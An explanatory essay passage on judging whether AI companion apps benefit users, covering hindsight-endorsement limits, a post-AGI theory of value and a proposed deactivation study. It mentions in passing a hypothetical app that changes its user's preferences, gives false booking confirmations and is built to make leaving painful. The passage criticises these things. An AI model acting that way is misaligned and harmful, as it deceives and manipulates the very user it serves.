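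Another proposed limit is that people should endorse what happened to them in hindsight. Alone, this limit has the same problem as the bottom row of Ben's table, where the app wins by changing him. The paper therefore adds that a system shouldn't make people's factual mistakes worse, which would rule out the false booking confirmations. When someone's wishes are unclear, the system should also keep their future options open, which for Ben would include his friendships. The paper leaves open how to measure all this and where to set the limits.

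Sales and usage stop being good evidence of benefit when a service creates the demand for itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) considers an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) makes expertise abundant. Companies could then become very good at satisfying wants that their own systems had created. Ruan would value a service by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Ben's subscription fee would count for little if the app left him with fewer friends and less control over his time.

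This resembles Nussbaum's approach and is open to Terlazzo's objection that someone must tell contented users they are wrong about what is good for them. Ruan tries to limit this problem by counting people's agency as part of value and by requiring a legitimate procedure for deciding how to measure value. A company that sells subscriptions would be a poor choice to run that procedure because it has a financial interest in the result.

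Companies could still collect better evidence than ratings. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study from before the 2018 US election in which people randomly assigned to deactivate Facebook reported greater wellbeing. An independent researcher could run a similar study of Ben's app with new volunteers. Half would get a version with plain goodbyes, and the other half would get the version that keeps people talking longest. After six months, everyone would take a month off, with support for anyone who struggled, and then decide whether to return. If people who had used the second version found the month harder but were no more likely to return, its design had probably made leaving more painful without making the app better.
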